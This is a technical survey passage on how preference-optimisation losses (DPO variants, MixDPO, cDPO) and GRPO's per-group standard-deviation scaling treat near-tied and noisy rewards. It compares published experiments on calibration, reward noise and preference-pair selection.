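L = −ω log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

This change gives the margin a finite best value of log ω, which is 0.06 for the near tie and 1.0 for the clear win. The loss is equivalent to a soft-label loss with label ω/(1 + ω), multiplied by 1 + ω.

On routing problems with 100 locations, the size used in training, the weighted and unweighted methods collected almost the same reward, 33.29 and 33.26. On problems with 1,000 locations, without further training, the weighted method collected 99.6 and the unweighted one 41.2. But on a version with random prizes and 500 locations, the weighted method did slightly worse. In a separate comparison on 100 locations, the unweighted method and the weighted one, with or without the confidence penalty, reached similar best rewards. The unweighted method's average reward varied widely during training, however.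 Adding the weights made the average steadier, and adding the penalty made it steadier still.

None of these experiments involved language, and their rewards were exact, so a gap of 0.01 was real but unimportant. In text, a gap that small may have the wrong sign, which strengthens the case for giving it little weight. But this weighting, like MPO's exponential weights, would also magnify a scoring error that produced a large gap.

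### Sensitivity that varies between examples

*MixDPO* requires neither scores nor soft labels. Imai and colleagues borrow the mixed logit model from economics, in which people differ in how sharply they respond to the same difference in value. Instead of fixing β, they draw it from a distribution and average the predicted probability:

L = −log E_β[σ(βΔ)]

Here Δ is the preferred response's log-ratio to the reference policy minus the rejected response's. The distribution is either log-normal or gamma, and learning it together with the model adds 2 to 10 per cent to the training time.

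The method uses the same distribution of β for every pair, although the paper describes it as giving less weight to ambiguous preferences. When training begins, Δ is zero, so the push on it is half the average β for near ties and clear wins alike. The method differs from DPO later, as Δ moves away from zero. If β is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the push on a pair at Δ = −50 is 0.047, compared with 0.099 for DPO at β = 0.1. At Δ = +50 it is 0.0019, compared with 0.0007 for DPO. Averaging over β therefore reduces the push from labels that contradict the model and slightly increases it on pairs the model has already learned. A near tie gets a smaller update than under DPO only if its label contradicts the model.

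The table shows win rates against the model before preference training, on 425 prompts per dataset. PRISM and Community Alignment contain judgements from many kinds of people on contested questions, while Anthropic HH comes from a smaller, more uniform group of annotators.

| Model and data | DPO (%) | Log-normal (%) | Gamma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, PRISM | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Community Alignment | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
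| Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic HH | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PRISM | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Community Alignment | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Anthropic HH | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The log-normal version never did worse than DPO here, but the gamma version lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. That drop does not fit Imai and colleagues' expectation that the method will behave like ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform. Some of the gains may also be noise. In the paper's fuller set of results, DPO scored 58.7 per cent with Pythia on PRISM, not 51.1. A log-normal distribution with fixed parameters scored 63.5 there, while the learned versions ranged from 61.0 to 65.0, so learning the distribution had no clear benefit.

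### Where training ends

These methods can have very different optima even when their first updates are similar. The table compares them on the running example, assuming 9.0 against 8.8 counts as a tie and 9.0 against 3.0 as a win for the tie-aware losses.

| Loss | First push: near tie, clear win | Best margin: near tie, clear win |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50, 0.50 | unlimited, unlimited |
| cDPO | 0.05, 0.50 | 0.2, 6 |
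| GDPO | 0.05, 0.50 | unlimited, unlimited |
| Gap weight, λ = 1 | 0.53, 1.37 | unlimited, unlimited |
| Gap weight with confidence penalty | 0.03, 0.87 | 0.06, 1.0 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0, 0.75 | 0, unlimited |
| Davidson | 0, 0.50 | 0, unlimited |

A positive weight changes how fast a margin grows but not the point where the slope of the loss is zero. Moving that point requires a term that pushes the margin in the opposite direction, such as the (1 − p) term in cDPO or the confidence penalty of Zhang and colleagues.

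Under GDPO, if the two margins could move freely with the same step size, the near tie's margin would be about 1.1 when the clear win's margin reached 3. After that, updates to the clear win's margin would shrink quickly, while updates to the near tie's margin would hardly change. The near tie would catch up at a margin of about 4.6 and then pull ahead, so the pair with the smaller reward gap would end with the larger margin. Stopping early avoids this, but the separation between near-tied responses then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on their rewards.

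## GRPO: dividing by the group's standard deviation

Soft labels and gap matching give near-tied responses small updates, but group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, can give them large ones. GRPO also normalises each reward against the other responses to the same prompt, but it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it magnifies differences more when the rewards are closer together. DeepSeek researchers introduced GRPO in 2024 to train a mathematics model, and the company's DeepSeek-R1 popularised it in 2025.

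The model in training writes a group of G responses to a prompt, and a rule or a reward model scores each one. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Apart from a KL penalty and a limit on how far one update can move the model, the update is

(1/G) Σ_i A_i ∇ log π(y_i)

so the push on response i is A_i/G. InfoNCA's push shrinks as the model approaches its target, but GRPO has no target. The model writes new responses at every step, and those with above-average rewards become more probable again.

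### Small gaps and full-sized updates

The table compares the running example with a group in which all four responses are nearly tied.

| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 8.8, 6.0, 3.0 | 2.44 | +0.94, +0.86, −0.29, −1.51 |
| 9.0, 8.9, 8.8, 8.7 | 0.11 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

The near-tied group gets full-sized updates from reward gaps of 0.1. The squared advantages in a group always add up to G, unless all the rewards are equal, in which case every advantage is zero. Under InfoNCA at temperature 1, the first push on the best response is +0.284 in the mixed group and +0.039 in the near-tied one. Under GRPO, it is +0.24 in the mixed group and +0.34 in the near-tied one.

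How strongly GRPO separates two responses with nearly equal rewards therefore depends on the other responses in the group. The responses scored 9.0 and 8.8 differ in advantage by 0.08 in the first group and by 1.79 in the second, which is 22 times as much.

In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the rewards are 9.0 and 8.8 or 9.0 and 3.0. GRPO then ignores the size of the gap, as DPO does with a hard label. This also affects where training ends. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and GRPO samples two at a time. On average, the reward term and the KL penalty balance once the log of the two responses' probability ratio has shifted by 1/β. In the KL-regularised optimum, the shift is the gap divided by β, so GRPO treats every gap as if it were one point. At β = 0.1, GRPO shifts the log-ratio by 10 for both pairs, whereas the optimal shift is 2 for 9.0 against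 8.8 and 60 for 9.0 against 3.0.

Implementations usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but this has little effect on most groups with nearly equal rewards. With a constant of 0.0001, a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.001 still gets advantages 91 per cent as large as it would without the constant.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

Much GRPO training uses problems that a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive an exact formula for the update in this case. If k of the G answers are right, the standard deviation is

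σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Each right answer has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ) and each wrong one has −k/(Gσ). Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π(y) over the right answers and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. Substituting the advantages into the update gives

k(G − k)/(G²σ) × (s₊ − s₋) = σ (s₊ − s₋)

because k(G − k)/G² is σ². The standard deviation that GRPO divides by is therefore also the factor that sets the size of its update. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity, and use it to compare GRPO with two popular variants from 2025. The table gives this factor for groups of eight.

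| Method | Treatment of σ | Factor | 1 of 8 right | 4 of 8 right | All right or all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by it | σ | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | Leaves out the division | σ² | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0 |
| DAPO | Divides by it, and replaces groups where it is zero | σ | 0.33 | 0.50 | Replaced |

(Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss handles response length, and DAPO makes several other changes.)

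A group of eight answers with only one right gets 66 per cent of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44 per cent under Dr. GRPO. The division therefore gives relatively more weight to problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong provide no training signal under either method. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be of this kind on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems, at the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B.

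Near ties are not much of a problem with binary rewards. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, σ lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51. The smallest possible gap between two different rewards is the difference between right and wrong. Checker mistakes can still do damage: if all eight answers are wrong and the checker marks one as right, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. With graded rewards, σ has no such lower limit, and the gap between two responses can be smaller than the noise in their scores. DAPO's filter does not help with this, because a near-tied group's standard deviation is small but not zero.

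### Noise in graded rewards

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the problem with a simple model. Each reward is the response's true quality plus noise, r_i = f_i + ε_i. If the noise has variance τ², the variance of the group's rewards is roughly Var(f) + τ². Dividing by the standard deviation scales the total to 1, of which noise makes up

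τ² / (Var(f) + τ²)

Suppose the rewards in the two example groups are the true qualities, and each measured score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise then makes up 4 per cent of the variance in the mixed group and 95 per cent in the near-tied one. The division gives both groups updates of the same size, whereas without it a typical advantage in the near-tied group would be about a fifth of the size of one in the mixed group. It therefore gives much more weight to the group whose ranking is mostly noise, though it doesn't make the ranking within either group less accurate.

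Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a related lower bound. For K sampled responses, the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate is at least

(1/K) × (τ² / V) × E‖∇ log π(y)‖²

where V is the variance of the rewards for that prompt. The ratio τ²/V is the share of noise just calculated, so the minimum error is about 24 times higher for the near-tied group if the last factor is the same for both.

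They also show that the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is at most √K × √V / τ. As printed, this bound is weak because V includes the noise, so √V/τ cannot drop below 1 even if every response is equally good. The noise averages out of the expected gradient, so the same proof works with the variance of the true qualities in place of V. For groups of four, the ratio is then at most 9.8 for the mixed example and 0.45 for the near-tied one.

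An error in one score can also change the advantages directly. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that an error of a given size changes the advantages more when the group's spread is smaller. If the score of 8.8 should have been 9.0, correcting it changes that response's advantage from +0.86 to +0.90 in the mixed group. In the near-tied group, the same correction changes it from −0.45 to +0.82, so training raises the response's probability instead of lowering it.

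Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt, each scored for quality by a reward model. One version of the reward was this score alone, and the other two multiplied it by a measure of how much the response differed from the rest of its group, in wording or in meaning. The table shows the results with and without the division.

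| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, creative writing (%) | Answers with distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The exception is well within the Arena-Hard margin of error, which is about 3 to 4 points for each figure. With right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, the division made little difference, as the noise model predicts. However, the experiment did not sort groups by the spread of their rewards, and removing the division also changes the average size of the updates, which could explain some of the improvement.

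Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also left out the division when they trained four models on graded rewards for writing and instruction following. All four improved, but the main results include no runs with the division for comparison.

### Small rewards that decide the update

The division can also magnify a reward that developers meant to be minor. Suppose an agent earns a large reward for completing a task and a bonus of up to 0.01 for good intermediate steps. If every attempt in a group fails, their rewards differ only in the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the bonus the same influence as one of up to 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in agents that earn a small extra reward for predicting what they will observe next, and links such rewards to training collapse.

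*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this division can magnify a small difference in reward. The researchers trained models to answer Reddit requests for recommendations with a list of 20 titles, such as films. One way to score a title is by the fraction of people replying to the request who suggested it. With 40 replies, a title that only one person suggested earns 1/40. If one list in a group of eight has that title in a given position and the others score zero there, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of about +2.6, the same as if all 40 people had suggested it.

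With these fractional rewards, one run on Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. The same reward worked well on Qwen3.5-2B once the researchers added a control on list length, so they describe the magnification as a worst case rather than a typical outcome. Because the Qwen setup changed both the model and the length control, it is hard to tell how much the division contributed to the Llama run's failure.

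*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generation, uses the term "illusory advantage" for near-equal scores that become large advantages. Images generated from the same prompt often look alike and get almost the same score, which makes σ small. If σ is treated as fixed, GRPO's gradient is proportional to 1/σ, so tiny differences in score lead to large updates. During training, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark pictures.

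To solve this, they compare every pair of images with a preference model and use each image's win rate as its reward. They argue that win rates are more spread out than scores, but GRPO's division cancels any uniform increase in spread. If the comparisons put four images in a consistent order, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The advantages are then +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as for the near-tied group in the first table. Any consistently ordered group of four would get these advantages, including one with scores of 9.0, 8.8, 6.0 and 3.0.

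Win rates therefore still give near-tied images full-sized updates. The advantage of win rates must come from the other part of the argument, that judging two similar images side by side is more reliable than scoring each separately. Wang, Li and colleagues report an overall improvement of 5.84 per cent on their own benchmark and less reward hacking. They also argue that smaller updates would not have been enough, because a biased reward model would still push training in the wrong direction, only more slowly.

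### Overconfident predictions

The division can cause trouble even when the reward has no scoring error, if the size of the gap between rewards carries information. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

Suppose the event happens 70 per cent of the time and the model gives two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the bolder prediction scores 0.25 more. If it does not, the bolder prediction scores 1.10 less. On average, 0.7 is better, because

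0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15

GRPO divides by a different standard deviation in each case, so the small gain becomes an advantage of +1 and the large loss becomes −1. The bolder prediction gains in 70 per cent of cases and loses in the other 30 per cent, so its average advantage is +0.4. By the same calculation, 0.99 has a higher average advantage than 0.9, so training pushes the predictions towards certainty.

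Bereket and Leskovec found this in both their experiments. The first used simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a positive answer. GRPO pushed the predictions to the lowest or highest available value. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect cells, using data from real CRISPR experiments.

| Measure | Simulated data, with → without division | CRISPR data, with → without division |
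|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.239 → 0.002 | 0.292 → 0.036 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.68 |

Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probabilities and how often the event happened. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation, were also well calibrated. These results are the clearest evidence against the division, since removing it fixed the problem in both experiments and the reason can be seen in the formula. Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

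### Reasons to keep the division

The usual argument for dividing is that rewards for different prompts may not be on the same scale. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which applies GRPO to a model for catalytic materials, gives this reason. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, whereas it would change the output of a softmax. Unlike gap matching, GRPO therefore corrects for a reward model that spreads its scores more widely on some kinds of prompt than on others.

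But prompts can also differ in reward spread because some have more at stake. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a trajectory planner, found that unsafe situations had more varied rewards than safe ones. GRPO therefore gave less weight to the cases that mattered most for safety. *Plan-R1* multiplies the centred rewards by a fixed constant instead of dividing them by σ.

Developers who stop dividing by σ need to use a constant in its place because of the KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ cannot exceed 1/2, so dividing by it at least doubles every centred reward. Developers have tuned β, the KL penalty's coefficient, with that increase in place. If they remove the division and change nothing else, the penalty becomes relatively stronger and can hold back learning. Comparisons that do not adjust for this may make removing the division look worse than it is.

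A second argument for dividing is that small reward gaps sometimes reflect real differences in quality. Late in training, all the responses to a prompt may be good, but an exact scorer can still give slightly better ones higher rewards. Without the division, such a prompt would have almost no influence on training. Li, Zhang and colleagues accept this, and conclude that dividing helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

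The third argument is about hard problems. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems, each represented by a single adjustable success rate. By the end, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. DAPO was faster than either but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation did not use language models. Dividing by σ also makes every update larger, which may explain part of GRPO's lead.

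Even with the division, GRPO gives right answers to very hard problems less weight than they should have. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace this to the groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which drop out of training. Suppose a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time. Any group of eight that contributes to training has at least one right answer, so its average success rate is at least 12.5 per cent. A right answer's advantage would be 4.36 if calculated from the true success rate, but it is at most 2.65 when calculated from the group. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

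*RAGEN-2* also compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, by training Qwen2.5-3B on four tasks. The table shows each method's best success rate.

| Task | Reward | GRPO (%) | Dr. GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | Graded | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| FrozenLake (navigation on slippery ground) | Right or wrong | 70.9 | 23.2 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | Graded | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Countdown (a numbers game) | Right or wrong | 95.7 | 96.5 |

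Removing the division made no difference on the two tasks with graded rewards, where, by the noise argument, it should have helped. It coincided with a large drop on FrozenLake. Dr. GRPO's other change and the shift in balance with the KL penalty may have contributed to the drop.

Wang, Gui and colleagues recommend another approach, training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards. This raised GRPO's score on Sokoban from 12.1 to 21.1 per cent but lowered its score on FrozenLake by 3 points. Averaged over the four tasks, GRPO improved by 3.7 points and Dr. GRPO by 0.8. This fits the idea that low-spread groups do more harm when the division enlarges their updates. But PPO improved by 6.9 points, so the division cannot be the only reason that filtering helps.

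A compromise is to divide by a single standard deviation computed across the whole batch. This still corrects for the overall scale of the rewards but keeps the differences in spread between prompts. If the two example groups formed a batch, the standard deviation of their centred rewards would be 1.73. The best response would have an advantage of +1.33 in the mixed group and +0.09 in the near-tied one.

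In the recommendation study, however, dividing by each group's own standard deviation often worked better. With Qwen3.5-2B and the fractional reward, the kind that had diverged on Llama, it raised the share of people's suggestions that the model found by 0.58 percentage points. With a right-or-wrong reward that counted a title if anyone had suggested it, the gain was 0.69 points, but it disappeared with larger models. With the original method, which scored each list against one person's suggestions, per-group division did better in six of ten combinations of model and dataset, and batch-level division did better in the other four.

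## Experiments that train on near-tied pairs

A loss should enlarge small reward gaps, as GRPO's does, only if those gaps carry information and are not mostly noise. Several groups have tested this by sorting preference pairs by reward gap and training separate models on the wide-gap and narrow-gap pairs.

### DPO on the narrowest gaps

Close scores are common in preference data. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that about half of the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback have a score gap below 1.0. Counts from a later experiment in the same paper imply that only 31 per cent have a gap below 1.0, and that half have a gap below 1.5. By either figure, a developer who drops every pair with a gap below 1.0 loses a lot of data.

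One experiment split the dataset into three groups by the reward gap between the two responses, drew 5,000 pairs from each group and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gaps narrowed. On the narrow pairs, the training loss also fell more slowly, and the labelled winner had the higher implicit reward less often. These results do not prove that the labels were wrong, because even with correct labels, 5,000 examples of a slight improvement would probably teach a model less than 5,000 of a large one.

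Pang and colleagues also trained models with DPO on 2,000 exactly tied pairs. The models learned little from these pairs, and their length-adjusted win rates moved in opposite directions. Llama-3-8B's fell from 3.7 per cent to 2.7 with pairs of good responses and 2.9 with pairs of bad ones, while Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4 per cent to 4.2 and 3.3 respectively. DPO on the whole dataset, which had about thirty times as many pairs, reached 9.4 per cent for Llama and 5.1 for Mistral.

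### Fine-tuning on the preferred response

Pang and colleagues found a better use for the narrow pairs. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the other pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and then applies supervised fine-tuning to the preferred responses in the 7,387 closest pairs, whose gaps are about half a point or less. It is unrelated to the *MixDPO* of Imai and colleagues, which draws β at random. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B.

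| Training | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| DPO, then fine-tuning on gaps up to 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| The same, with gaps up to 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| The same, with gaps up to 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| DPO on the closest tenth, fine-tuning on the next tenth | 8.7 | 30.3 |

Part of the improvement over DPO may come from training settings, since the DPO model was released by another team. With Llama, the method also scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard (16.6 against 20.4). With Mistral-7B, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.1 to 7.7 per cent and left the Arena-Hard score almost unchanged.

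A cleaner comparison kept the DPO stage the same and varied only what came next. Fine-tuning on the closest pairs gave a higher length-adjusted win rate than leaving them out, and lowered the raw rate only slightly. In the last row of the table, which Pang and colleagues present as a test of robustness to scoring errors, the closest pairs get DPO and pairs with slightly wider gaps get fine-tuning. The length-adjusted win rate drops by almost 6 points, although each loss still gets the same number of pairs.

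However, supervised fine-tuning never compares the two responses. Its success shows that the preferred responses in close pairs are useful training text, but the rejected responses, which scored only half a point lower, may be equally useful. Fine-tuning on the rejected responses instead would show whether the ranking mattered. The paper reports supervised controls only for the whole dataset, where fine-tuning Llama on every preferred response lowered its length-adjusted win rate to 0.3 per cent.

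### Close pairs and reversed pairs

A low score for narrow-gap pairs could also come from mislabelled pairs, if the selection includes both. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds in *Less is More*. They scored the responses in three datasets with a Skywork reward model and trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on sets of 2,000 pairs. In some pairs, the reward model strongly favoured the response that the dataset labelled as the loser. The table gives win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

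| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Widest gap in favour of the labelled winner | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Gap near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Widest gap in favour of the labelled loser | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Whole dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Models trained on close pairs scored 5 to 10 points lower than those trained on random pairs, and models trained on reversed pairs scored 15 to 57 points lower. The loss on reversed pairs fell as quickly as on correctly labelled pairs with the widest gaps, but on close pairs it levelled off at a higher value. Reversed labels apparently have a consistent but wrong pattern that a model can learn, while the labels on close pairs have less of a pattern.

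Reversed pairs are common in public data. *When Data is the Algorithm* checked five popular datasets with a different reward model, FsfairX. In four, including UltraFeedback, the labelled winner scored higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Labels and scores conflicted less often in the fifth, a collection of programming answers, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot.

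Removing the conflicting pairs did not help much by itself. The researchers combined all five datasets, keeping only pairs that had good prompts and whose order the reward model confirmed. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.2 over 14 benchmarks when trained on this mixture, compared with 54.0 when trained on the best existing dataset. The average rose to 56.0 only after they added more mathematics, programming and instruction-following pairs.

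Deng and colleagues also explain how noise weakens training on unfiltered data. Suppose the true reward gap is d, but each label comes from a judge who perceives d + ζ, where ζ is a random error. The win rate in the training data is then the average of σ(d + ζ). When the preference is clear, σ is flattening out, so an error that lowers the perceived gap reduces the win rate more than an equal error in the other direction raises it. This pulls the average closer to one half than σ(d) is.

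For example, let ζ be +2 or −2 with equal probability. A true gap of 2 then gives a win rate of (σ(4) + σ(0))/2 = 0.74 instead of 0.88, so the best margin shrinks from 2 to 1.05. For a true gap of 0.2, the best margin shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08. Both margins stay positive, but the smaller one becomes very hard to detect.

Selecting pairs with a wide measured gap counteracts the shrinkage in two ways. Errors are less likely to reverse the ranking in such pairs, and the selection favours pairs in which error widened the gap. The second effect exaggerates preferences without measuring them better. Deng and colleagues accept this and recommend early stopping or regularisation to limit it.

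Their own selection method, BeeS, combines the reward model's gap with the implicit reward gap of a small DPO-trained model. It turns each gap into a probability p_i that the label is right, and then computes

Π p_i / (Π p_i + Π (1 − p_i))

BeeS combines probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.9, but 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5, so a low probability from one source can cancel a high one from the other. In four settings with Llama-3-8B, training on the 10 per cent of pairs that BeeS ranked highest gave length-adjusted win rates 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than training on the full data.

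In the same experiments, training on "Low-Gap" pairs, whose two responses scored nearly the same on how closely they related to the prompt, sometimes worked well. For the instruction-tuned Llama on UltraFeedback, these pairs gave a win rate of 28.2 per cent, compared with 22.7 for random pairs and 26.3 for pairs with the widest reward gaps. This is not evidence in favour of near-tied rewards, because two responses can relate to a prompt equally closely and still differ a lot in quality.

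### Which two responses to pair

Developers who generate their own responses can choose the reward gap within each pair. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of four models with DPO.

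Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it worked best in most cases. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a follow-up with 400 responses per prompt. The model scored 23.8 per cent before this training.

| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 (%) | Chosen: μ + 2σ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
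| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

Pairs with narrow reward gaps raised the win rate least, but the gains were still noticeable. Training on the best response against one at μ + 2σ raised it by almost 5 points, and a gap of one standard deviation near the top raised it by 11. The order of two good responses therefore carried some information, at least when the model itself generated them and a strong reward model ranked them. Beyond a certain width, widening the gap added little. Moving the rejected response from the mean to μ − 2σ gained 1 point in one column and 4 in the other.

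Training on pairs with the widest gap gave clearly worse results than training on pairs with the best-performing gap. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and argue that the loss, log σ(r(w) − r(l)), saturates when the rewards are far apart. But DPO's loss contains only implicit rewards, which start at zero however far apart the explicit scores are. A more likely explanation is that the worst of 400 responses is often an oddity, such as a text that breaks off halfway, which a model can learn to avoid without learning much about quality.

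For practical use, they recommend pairing the best response with the worst of five random ones, as a stand-in for one with reward μ − 2σ. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, rather than 2, but judging by the table, this difference hardly matters.

These gaps are measured in standard deviations of each prompt's own scores, as in GRPO. If a prompt's responses have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, responses scored 9.0 and 8.8 are four standard deviations apart and would form a recommended pair. The experiment shows that pairing responses with distant scores works better than pairing those with close scores for the same prompt, but it doesn't show whether a prompt is worth keeping when all its responses score nearly the same.

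### Small implicit gaps

One study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) argue in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* that the most useful pairs are those with a small gap between implicit rewards. They measured the gap with a Llama-3 model that had already gone through preference training, kept the lowest 10 per cent of pairs in each of four datasets, and trained another 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. Length-adjusted win rates were 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10 per cent, and matched or beat those from training on the full data.

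Qi and colleagues argue that, among pairs the model already orders correctly, DPO's weight σ(−m) is largest when the margin m is near zero. This is true when m comes from the model being trained, but they measured the gap between responses with a different model. In the model they trained, every pair started with the same weight.

They also did not necessarily select near ties, because they ranked pairs by the signed gap, which puts a pair at −5 before one at 0. The first pairs they chose are therefore those on which the selecting model scores the labelled loser furthest above the labelled winner. If that model disagreed with the labels as often as the reward model in *When Data is the Algorithm* did, it would disagree with the label on every pair in the lowest tenth.

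One of their results suggests that training on only the very lowest-ranked pairs harms accuracy. They trained reward models on parts of SHP, a large dataset of human preferences, and accuracy was 70.6 per cent with the lowest 10 per cent of pairs but only 62.8 per cent with the lowest 5 per cent. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because the smaller share still contained about 19,000 pairs, and fewer than 8,000 were enough to reach 75.9 per cent on another dataset.

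Deng and colleagues got a much worse result from the same kind of selection. When they chose the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit gaps, the win rate was 37 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for random pairs. The model they used to select pairs had trained on a sample of the same dataset, so the pairs where it strongly disagreed with the labels may have been more likely to be mislabelled. They also took a smaller and more extreme part of the data. Neither difference fully explains the contrast.

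### Comparing the two gaps

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, had already offered a way to reconcile advice of both kinds. The explicit gap measures how far apart two responses should be, while the implicit gap measures how far apart the model has placed them. The difference shows how much is left to learn:

score = |explicit gap| − |implicit gap|

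DPO's implicit rewards cannot rank pairs before training, so the experiments use SimPO's per-token reward instead. The table applies the formula to some made-up pairs and one real example from the paper.

| Pair | Explicit gap | Implicit gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear win, already learned | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Clear win, not yet learned | 6 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Near tie, model undecided | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
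| Near tie, model strongly prefers one response | 0.2 | 4 | −3.8 |
| Real example: reward model favours a wrong answer | 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 |

A small implicit gap is therefore valuable when the explicit gap is wide. The score can never exceed the explicit gap, so a near tie always ranks low, whatever its implicit gap. This resolves much of the apparent conflict without giving near ties any special value.

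The absolute values protect against errors in the reward model. In the real example, subtracting the signed gaps would give 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and put a mislabelled pair near the top of the list. However, if the reward model had been right and the language model badly wrong, the score would also have been 0.7, and selection would have left out a pair needed for training. GPT-4 agreed with the labels noticeably more often on pairs selected with the absolute values than without them, so the benefit seems to outweigh this drawback on this data.

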